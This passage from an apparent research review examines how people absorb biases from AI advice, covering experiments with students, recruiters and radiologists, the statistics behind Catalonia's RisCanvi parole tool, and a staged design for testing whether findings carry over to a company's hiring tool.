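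A shift in the students' threshold would explain both results. Suppose a sample is positive when more than half of its cells are dark, and the AI keeps calling samples with 40% dark cells positive. A student who learns from this to say "positive" at around 40% will also say it at 50%, but will still correctly reject samples with 30%. This fits the low error rate on the other samples. Benk and Miller found a similar shift in their word puzzles.

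Students never learned whether their answers were right, so they could not discover that the new threshold was wrong. The second phase came straight after the first, so the experiment does not show how long the effect lasts. The researchers also kept the AI's errors out of the first ten cases so that students would not lose trust in it early on. Students might have learned less from the AI if it had made an obvious mistake at the start.

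*Warning people about the risk of AI error*, a follow-up to this research, reports that such a warning makes people less likely to acquire an AI's bias. It also notes that the AI's errors in the 2023 experiments were noticeable and that participants could do the task well alone. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* reports that people became more biased after repeatedly using biased AI in a range of tasks, including one with a widely used text-to-image tool, so the effect is not limited to invented systems.

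Kuhl and Bush's results are harder to interpret. Later choices moved towards the gender the AI had favoured among people who had seen no explanations, but away from it among those who had seen counterfactual explanations. The difference between the groups was statistically significant (p = 0.003), and Kuhl and Bush suggest that explanations may have made people push back against the AI, perhaps without being fully aware of its bias. But they had predicted that both groups would move towards the AI's bias, and they found no significant shift in that direction when they combined the groups.

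The measurement also uses very few decisions. To separate gender from merit, Kuhl and Bush counted only pairs in which the man and the woman had the same total score. The difference in total scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points. If the differences followed a normal curve, about 8% of pairs would tie, or about one in each block of 14 mixed pairs. Only 130 of the 294 participants had a tied pair both before and after using the AI, and most of them probably had just one or two each time. One changed choice could therefore move a participant's score from one extreme to the other. The reversal needs a replication with many more tied pairs before anyone relies on it.

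Wilson and colleagues cite studies, including Schoeffer, De-Arteaga and Kühl (2024), which found that whether explanations reduce overreliance often depends on their type. For example, a counterfactual explanation that mentions only education gives an innocent reason for a recommendation that the AI based on gender.

### When the bias is rare

Organisations usually want to know how much a biased tool would change their decisions overall. Suppose biased advice in an experiment widens the gap between the selection rates of men and women by 20 percentage points on the cases it affects, but the bias in the organisation's tool affects only 3% of cases. If people follow the biased advice equally often in both settings, the average effect across all the organisation's cases is 0.03 × 20 = 0.6 percentage points.

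An average this small can hide serious harm. If staff use the tool to choose between a man and a woman 100,000 times, the bias affects 3,000 of those choices. A gap 20 points wider means women win 10 fewer of every 100 affected choices, so 300 women lose a place they would otherwise have got. If the affected cases mostly involve women returning from a career break, the effect on that group is still 20 points, despite the small average.

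The calculation also depends on people following biased advice as often when it is rare as when it is common. The résumé experiment offers limited support for this, since people's choices shifted roughly in proportion to how often the advice favoured one group. But no participant saw enough rounds to learn how common the bias was, and even the moderate bias was much more frequent than 3%.

People might follow biased advice more when the bias is rare. They come to trust a tool that gives sensible advice 97% of the time, and may stop checking it. In Anthis and colleagues' experiment, people bid more to use a tool after seeing it make fewer errors. People also see fewer examples of a rare bias, so the pattern is harder to notice. If these two factors raised the gap on affected cases from 20 to 30 points, the average effect across all cases would be 0.9 points.

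People could also follow a biased recommendation less if the bias appears rarely. After hundreds of sensible recommendations, a strange one may stand out, especially if the rejected candidate is clearly better. People who see a bias constantly may instead take it for the employer's policy, or come to share it. If the gap on affected cases fell to 5 points, the average effect across all cases would be only 0.15 points.

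A third possibility is that the bias spreads to cases in which the advice itself is sound, as it spread to the evenly balanced tissue samples. If a share *p* of cases is affected, the gap widens by *d* points on those and by *s* points on all the others, then

$$\text{average effect} = p\,d + (1 - p)\,s$$

With *p* at 3% and *d* at 20, a spillover of one point would raise the average from 0.6 to about 1.6 points. Most of the harm would then come from cases in which the tool's recommendations would pass an audit for fairness. The medical students encountered the bias in 17% of cases, and it is unknown whether a bias encountered in only 3% would spread this way.

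A researcher could test this by varying how often biased advice appears early in a long session, for example in 3%, 10% or 30% of cases. All participants would then see the same few biased recommendations near the end, followed by some cases without advice. Responses to these final cases would show whether people follow biased advice more or less often when it has been rare, and whether the bias carries over to decisions they make without advice. The study would need many participants, because each would contribute only a few useful answers.

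### Separating the bias from the advice

People may choose differently with a biased model simply because they have advice. Advice may lead them to pay more attention to test scores, for example, or to spend less time on each file. Suppose people choose the man in 46% of mixed pairs when they work alone, in 50% with a fair model and in 54% with a biased one. Without the fair model for comparison, researchers would attribute the whole 8-point change to bias, but half of it would have happened with a fair model too.

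Something like this happened in the Joint Research Centre's experiment. Professionals without AI slightly favoured women, and that preference disappeared among those with the fair model, so comparing the generic model only with no AI would have exaggerated the effect of its bias. The team's accounts of the generic model's effect also differ. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (2024), a conference paper on the same experiment, says that discrimination against men turned into discrimination against women. The results chapter of the full report says only that men faced less discrimination with either model. Both agree that the generic model moved choices towards men, but it is less certain that women ended up at a disadvantage overall.

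A fair model also has to match the biased one in other ways. Gaudeul and colleagues made their fair model by removing gender and nationality from the inputs, which lowered its measured accuracy in the lending task from 92% to 85%, so any difference between the two groups could be due to accuracy as well as bias. Wilson and colleagues avoided this problem because all their qualified candidates were equally good. Their neutral advice recommended one candidate from each group. For high-status jobs, people chose White candidates about as often with this advice as with no advice. For low-status jobs, the share who chose more White candidates was 41% without advice and 54% with neutral advice. That difference was not significant, but it is large enough that advice alone might have had some effect.

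Kuhl and Bush had no fair model, but comparing two opposite biases partly makes up for its absence. If people choose the man 70% of the time when the AI favours men and 30% of the time when it favours women, the 40-point difference must come from the direction of the bias, provided the groups are otherwise alike. The comparison does not show how much each bias changed people's choices, because nobody knows what they would have chosen with fair advice. The groups may also have differed slightly, since Kuhl and Bush recruited them one after another.

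The tissue experiment had no accurate AI for comparison either, but its AI was biased only on samples with 40% dark cells. If using an AI had made students careless, they should have made more errors on the other samples too once the advice stopped. They made slightly fewer errors on those samples than students who had never had the advice, so it is reasonable to attribute the errors on the 40% samples to the biased advice.

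Researchers also need a group without AI, because even a fair model could in theory make discrimination worse. Gaudeul and colleagues illustrate this with an argument from the economist T. A. Khan. Suppose a woman would produce work of quality 7 and a man work of quality 6, and a manager hires the man unless the woman is better by more than 2. Working alone, the manager judges quality imprecisely and may rate the woman 8 and the man 5, and so hire her. An accurate and fair model gives scores of 7 and 6. This removes the errors that sometimes helped the woman, so the manager hires the man.

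They found no sign of this among the professionals. People who said beforehand that they preferred men or Germans were more likely to choose them, and this link was about equally strong whether they used the generic model, the fair model or no AI. The fair model did not stop people from acting on their own preferences, so even the group that used it is not a baseline free of discrimination.

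## Checking a laboratory result against decisions made at work

Researchers in a laboratory know which advice was wrong and can record what people thought before they saw the advice. Workplaces usually have neither, so a figure from a deployed system can look like a laboratory measure of reliance but measure something else.

### A disagreement rate of 3.2%

AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* describes how prison staff use the RisCanvi risk tool. They interview each inmate every six months, rate a set list of risk factors and enter the ratings into a program, which returns a low, medium or high level for risks such as violent reoffending. About a hundred "validators" then check whether the level fits the information their colleagues entered. The Spanish magazine Telos reports that the newspaper La Vanguardia found staff had gone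 against the algorithm in only 3.2% of 89,638 uses since 2009. Agudo and colleagues cite the 3.2% as a sign of excessive compliance.

Staff who differed from the tool in only 3.2% of cases may have deferred to it, or they may have reached the same levels by their own judgment. If they would also have differed from it in 3.2% of cases when judging alone, the tool changed nothing. If they would have differed in 30% of cases, and never moved away from a level they shared with the tool, then they gave way in 26.8 of every 30 disagreements, or 89%.

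Staff are also likely to agree with RisCanvi even when they don't defer to it, because the tool uses ratings they supply and its result partly reflects their own view of the inmate. Someone who thinks an inmate is dangerous can also rate borderline factors as higher risk and then agree with the result.

Staff can also accept the level without acting on it. A Catalan official told AlgorithmWatch that inmates may stay in prison despite a low rating or leave despite a high one. The 3.2% therefore does not measure how much the tool affects parole. Gemma Galdon Clavell, head of the auditing firm Eticas, told Euronews (2024) that nobody measures how staff handle the algorithm's suggestions.

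### A positive predictive value of 18%

Agudo and colleagues compare the 3.2% with RisCanvi's positive predictive value of 18%, which means that 18% of positive predictions came true. Martínez Garay (2016) calculated this value in *Errores conceptuales en la estimación de riesgo de reincidencia*, using official data on 648 people who finished prison sentences in 2010 and were followed for three and a half years on average.

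| RisCanvi level | People | Reoffended violently | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 130 | 34 | 26.2% |
| Moderate | 171 | 20 | 11.7% |
| Low | 347 | 16 | 4.6% |
| All | 648 | 70 | 10.8% |

The 18% covers people rated high or moderate risk (54 of 301). The figure for those rated high risk alone was 26%, but Agudo and colleagues give it as 18%. In the same data, the tool's sensitivity was 77%, which means that 77% of the inmates who reoffended had a medium or high rating. AlgorithmWatch wrongly takes it to mean that 77 of every 100 inmates rated medium or high went on to reoffend.

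The 18% figure does show that an official who reads a moderate or high rating as a forecast of violence will be wrong more than four times out of five. Agudo and colleagues point out that staff do not see this figure when they use the tool. But it doesn't show that staff should have overridden four ratings out of five. The ratings were informative, since people rated high reoffended violently almost six times as often as people rated low. An official who lowered all 301 moderate and high ratings to "low" would have been wrong about 54 people. Overriding ratings helps only if staff can identify the people who will reoffend, and these data cannot show whether they can.

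The 97% rate at which staff agree with the tool includes low ratings, and 95.4% of the people with a low rating did not reoffend violently. It is therefore also misleading to say that staff agree 97% of the time with a tool that is right 18% of the time. The ratings may also affect the outcomes. RisCanvi is part of a programme for managing risk, as Martínez Garay notes, so a high rating can lead to treatment or closer supervision. If that works, the person does not reoffend and the rating counts as a false alarm.

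The figure is also old. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit of the current tool, found that the full version gave a high rating to 27.7% of violent reoffenders and 9.9% of everyone else. At those rates, about 25% of the people rated high would reoffend violently in a group where 10.8% of all members do, but only about 13% would in a group where 5% do.

The Catalan authorities could learn more from records they probably already hold. The program uses fixed cut-offs to turn scores into levels, so a researcher could compare parole decisions for inmates just above and just below a cut-off, as in the study of flags on veterinary X-rays. A sudden drop in the parole rate at the cut-off would show that the level itself influences decisions. The researcher would first have to check whether scores bunch on one side of the cut-off, which would suggest that staff adjust their ratings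 to get the level they want.

### Staff who override or ignore a tool

Not every deployed system has a rate as low as Catalonia's. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode the recommendations of risk tools. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes a large pilot in which researchers gave randomly chosen caseworkers access to a tool that suggested programmes for job seekers. The caseworkers largely ignored it.

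How often judges override a tool is weak evidence of how good their oversight is, because an override may correct the tool's mistake or introduce one of the judge's own. Fogliato and colleagues cite several long-term studies that argued that risk tools did not substantially improve judges' decisions and in some cases amplified existing disparities.

Researchers can tell whether people are correcting a tool or interfering with it only if they know which advice was wrong. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) had this information for a tool that helps staff screen calls to a child maltreatment hotline, because a technical fault had caused some scores to be miscalculated. The screeners were less likely to follow a score when it misestimated the risk, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The lay participants in the skin-lesion study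 showed no such ability to spot errors.

This is good evidence that practitioners can catch some errors in real work, but weaker evidence about errors in general. A miscalculated score may conflict with what the caller has just described, while a score that is slightly too high for every poor family may never look odd. The faulty scores also were not assigned at random, so the affected calls may have differed from the others in ways that made screeners act differently.

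A randomised trial can show how a tool affects decisions, which an override rate cannot. Kosuke Imai and colleagues ran one in Dane County, Wisconsin, randomly selecting which of 1,891 first arrests would have a pretrial risk assessment given to the judge. Receiving the assessment made little overall difference to the judge's decisions. This average may hide changes in opposite directions, since the analysis suggested more lenient decisions for women and stricter ones for men whom the assessment rated as risky. The same overall result could occur with very different override rates. If a judge follows the recommendation in 70% of cases with the assessment and would have made the recommended decision in 70% of cases without it, the assessment has not changed how often the judge's decisions match the recommendations.

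### Professional radiologists in an experiment

Some experiments fall between the online study and the courtroom by having practitioners do something close to their usual work. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) recruited 227 professional radiologists, most through companies that read scans remotely for American healthcare providers. The radiologists used a screen much like their usual one to examine chest X-rays from a set of 324 real patients. For each medical condition, they gave a probability and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologists also saw an AI's probabilities, the patient's clinical history, both or neither.

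Most chest conditions have no definitive test, so five experienced chest specialists supplied the reference answers. The participants were about as accurate as the radiologists who originally diagnosed these patients, and a bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. Both results suggest that the participants tried about as hard as radiologists do at work, which is rarely clear in studies of crowd workers.

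The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its predictions, their estimates moved about 18% closer to the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate and took about 4% longer. The clinical history, which the AI had not used, reduced their error by 4%. The AI's predictions made the radiologists more accurate when it gave a condition a very low probability, and less accurate when it gave a middling one.

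Agarwal and colleagues explain this with a model of how the radiologists combined the two opinions. It uses log-odds, the logarithm of the chance that a condition is present divided by the chance that it is absent:

$$\text{final log-odds} = b \times \text{evidence from the AI} + d \times \text{own log-odds}$$

Someone who combined two independent opinions correctly would have *b* and *d* equal to 1. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.87 for *d*. Suppose a radiologist puts the chance of a condition at 20%, and the AI's result is four times as likely if the condition is present as if it is absent. If the two opinions are independent, the correct combined estimate is 50%. With the estimated weights, and leaving out the model's constant term, she would say about 30%.

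The AI's predictions sometimes did harm because the radiologists treated them as independent evidence. The AI and the radiologist look at the same X-ray and often react to the same shadow, so the AI's opinion partly repeats the radiologist's. The radiologists' other mistake, giving the AI too little weight, cannot explain the harm, because a small step in the right direction is still an improvement. The researchers sorted the cases by how counting the shared evidence twice should affect the radiologist's estimate.

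| If the radiologist treats the AI's opinion as independent | Share of cases | Observed change in average error |
|---|---|---|
| She moves the right way and not too far | 24.7% | −0.111 |
| She moves the right way, but possibly too far | 53.8% | +0.033 |
| She moves the wrong way | 21.5% | +0.043 |

These three changes add up to almost exactly zero when each is weighted by how common it is. A researcher who reported only this average might conclude that the radiologists had ignored the AI, even though there were sizeable gains and losses.

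In the laboratory experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, people helped by an AI that was better than them usually did worse than the AI alone. The same was true of most of these radiologists, who would have done better by copying the AI. Overreliance alone does not explain this, because the radiologists gave the AI too little weight overall, even though it misled them in some cases.

The experiment still differed from clinical work because no patient's treatment depended on the answers and the radiologists moved a slider instead of writing a report. The AI dates from 2019 and used only the image. A newer system that also used the clinical history might leave radiologists with less to add.

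### Predicting is only part of deciding

Most participants in these studies predict what will happen, while a judge has to decide what to do. Fogliato and colleagues analysed real judicial decisions alongside their participants' predictions, and found that the seriousness of the crime affected the decisions but not the predictions. The decisions also depended on how likely the offender was to be rearrested. Studies of this kind deliberately leave out factors that matter to a decision but not to a prediction, such as the defendant's culpability or ability to pay bail.

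Suppose a tool gives two offenders the same 40% risk of rearrest, and a judge jails the one who committed armed robbery but not the one who stole a coat. She may agree with both predictions, but a researcher who assumed that everyone with the same risk should get the same sentence would count one of her decisions as an override of the tool.

Even when the prediction matters most, people need not use 50% as their threshold for acting. Agarwal and colleagues estimated that the typical radiologist treats a false alarm as half as bad as a missed condition. For a radiologist with that view, it makes sense to recommend follow-up whenever the probability of the condition exceeds one third. At 40%, for example, they would recommend it even though the condition is probably absent. Fogliato and colleagues' lay participants also often predicted a rearrest when they had put its chance well below 50%,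 so researchers cannot safely infer people's yes-or-no answers from their probability estimates.

A laboratory result about predictions can still help to forecast an effect on decisions, but only if researchers also measure how predictions affect decisions. Suppose a tool raises a judge's estimates of risk by 10 percentage points, and past sentences show that each 10-point increase raises the chance of prison by 4 points. The forecast is then that the tool will raise the chance of prison by 4 points. This assumes that the tool doesn't change the judge's other priorities. Seeing a risk score on every file might lead her to think more about risk and less about culpability, and an experiment that measures only predictions would not detect that change.

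### Testing whether a finding carries over to a hiring tool

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* asks researchers to specify which population, task, organisation and AI system they expect a finding to apply to, and what further evidence would show that it applies more widely. An invented example shows how a researcher could gather that evidence in stages.

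Suppose lay participants in a laboratory study accept 40% of a hiring tool's wrong recommendations when they see the advice first, and 28% when they rate the candidate first. A delivery company with 60 recruiters wants to know whether they should switch to rating candidates first.

The company begins by describing its own setting. Its recruiters see a recommendation beside each application and decide whom to interview. They spend about three minutes on an application in quiet weeks and 45 seconds in busy ones. They never learn how rejected applicants would have done. An audit has shown that the tool underrates people returning from a career break, an error that affects 4% of applications. This description shows where the workplace differs from the laboratory, though it does not strengthen the laboratory result.

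Next, a researcher repeats the experiment with the company's past applications, still using lay participants. The comparison group receives advice in the current order, and nobody receives outcome feedback, because the recruiters get none. A panel of senior recruiters who have not seen the tool's recommendations can supply the reference answers.

The mix of cases may change the result a good deal. Suppose that judging first reduced acceptance of wrong advice by 20 points when the candidates were close and by 4 points when one was clearly better. Half of the wrong recommendations in the original study concerned close candidates, which gives the average of 12 points. If only a quarter of the company's do, the expected effect is

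$$0.25 \times 20 + 0.75 \times 4 = 8 \text{ points}$$

This calculation works only if the effect on each type of case stays the same, so the researcher should run the matched experiment as well as reweighting the old results.

The tool's errors need the same care, because deployed tools can fail very differently from laboratory models. Liu and colleagues describe a widely used sepsis warning system that missed 67% of patients with sepsis and issued alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. Staff who see that many alerts may stop reading them. For the hiring tool, one group of participants should see the career-break error at its natural rate of 4%. Another group can see it more often, so the researcher has enough cases to analyse.

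Some features of the work have no single value for the experiment to match. For example, the company has both quiet and busy weeks, so the researcher varies the time limit as well as the order of advice. People might accept the following shares of wrong recommendations.

| | Recommendation first | Own rating first |
|---|---|---|
| Three minutes per application | 40% | 32% |
| 45 seconds per application | 46% | 44% |

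A researcher who tested the two features separately would find that haste adds 6 points and judging first removes 8, and would forecast 38% for hurried recruiters who judge first. Testing both together gives 44%, because people with 45 seconds barely form a view of their own. Estimating how much haste changes the effect of judging first takes about four times as many participants as estimating the effect itself with equal precision, because the first estimate is half as precise as the second with the same number of participants.

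The fourth stage is to repeat the experiment with recruiters. Most published studies never reach this stage because they use lay participants. Agudo and colleagues defended their lay sample by citing research in which laypeople and professionals behaved alike. But *A Comparative User Study of Human Predictions in Algorithm-Supported Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2022) found that participants the researchers had specifically targeted were more accurate than crowd workers on the same task. Human resources staff in the Joint Research Centre study also followed advice much less readily than the lay résumé screeners in another experiment. Because recruiters are scarce, each could work under both orders on different applications, as most of the radiologists did with their four kinds of information.

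Finally, the company runs a field trial. Comparing results before and after the change would not be enough, because organisations often change other things at the same time. New Jersey's pretrial jail population fell by 67% after the state adopted algorithmic risk assessment, but Liu and colleagues warn that the effect of such tools is hard to separate from that of wider reforms.

The company should randomly assign recruiters rather than individual applications, since a recruiter who judges applications before seeing the AI's advice in the morning may keep the habit in the afternoon. If recruiters in one office share advice, it should assign offices instead. The guidelines list other threats that are specific to AI. The supplier may update the model halfway through, so the company should fix the version. Recruiters in the comparison group may also paste applications into a chatbot on their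 own, so the company should check for that.

Assigning recruiters makes the trial much less informative than the number of applications suggests. If the correlation between one recruiter's decisions is *ρ* and each recruiter handles *n* applications, the effective sample size is

$$\frac{\text{number of applications}}{1 + (n - 1)\rho}$$

With 60 recruiters, 200 applications each and a correlation of 0.05 between decisions by the same recruiter, the 12,000 applications provide about as much information as 1,100 independent ones. The guidelines also require *p* < 0.005 for new causal claims, which takes about 70% more data than the usual 0.05 for the same chance of detecting an effect. The advantage Green and Chen found for judging first would not have met this standard.

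Nobody sees how rejected applicants would have performed, so the panel of senior recruiters can rate a random sample of applications from both groups without knowing the tool's advice or the decision. The panel may share the recruiters' prejudices, so the company could also interview a small random share of the people it would otherwise have rejected.

The trial compares two ways of using the tool. To show whether the tool is worth having, it would also need a third group working as the company would without it, perhaps with a simple checklist. Liu and colleagues call this alternative the "bureaucratic counterfactual".

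If each stage finds that judging first helps, the company can make the following claims.

| Evidence so far | Claim it allows |
|---|---|
| Original study and a description of the company | Judging first reduced acceptance of wrong hiring advice among lay participants in one experiment. |
| Matched experiment | It also does so when lay participants judge this company's applications, with advice and errors like those of its tool. |
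| Combined variations | The reduction is about 8 points with three minutes per application and about 2 points with 45 seconds. |
| Experiment with recruiters | Recruiters also accept less wrong advice when they judge first, at least when nobody's job depends on it. |
| Field trial | Judging first reduced acceptance of wrong advice by the measured amount among this company's recruiters, with this version of the tool, during the trial. |

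The company can act before completing every stage. If the recruiters in the fourth stage show no benefit and the estimate is precise, the company can drop the idea and save the cost of a trial. If they show a benefit only when they have three minutes, hiring more recruiters for the busy weeks may help more than changing the screen.
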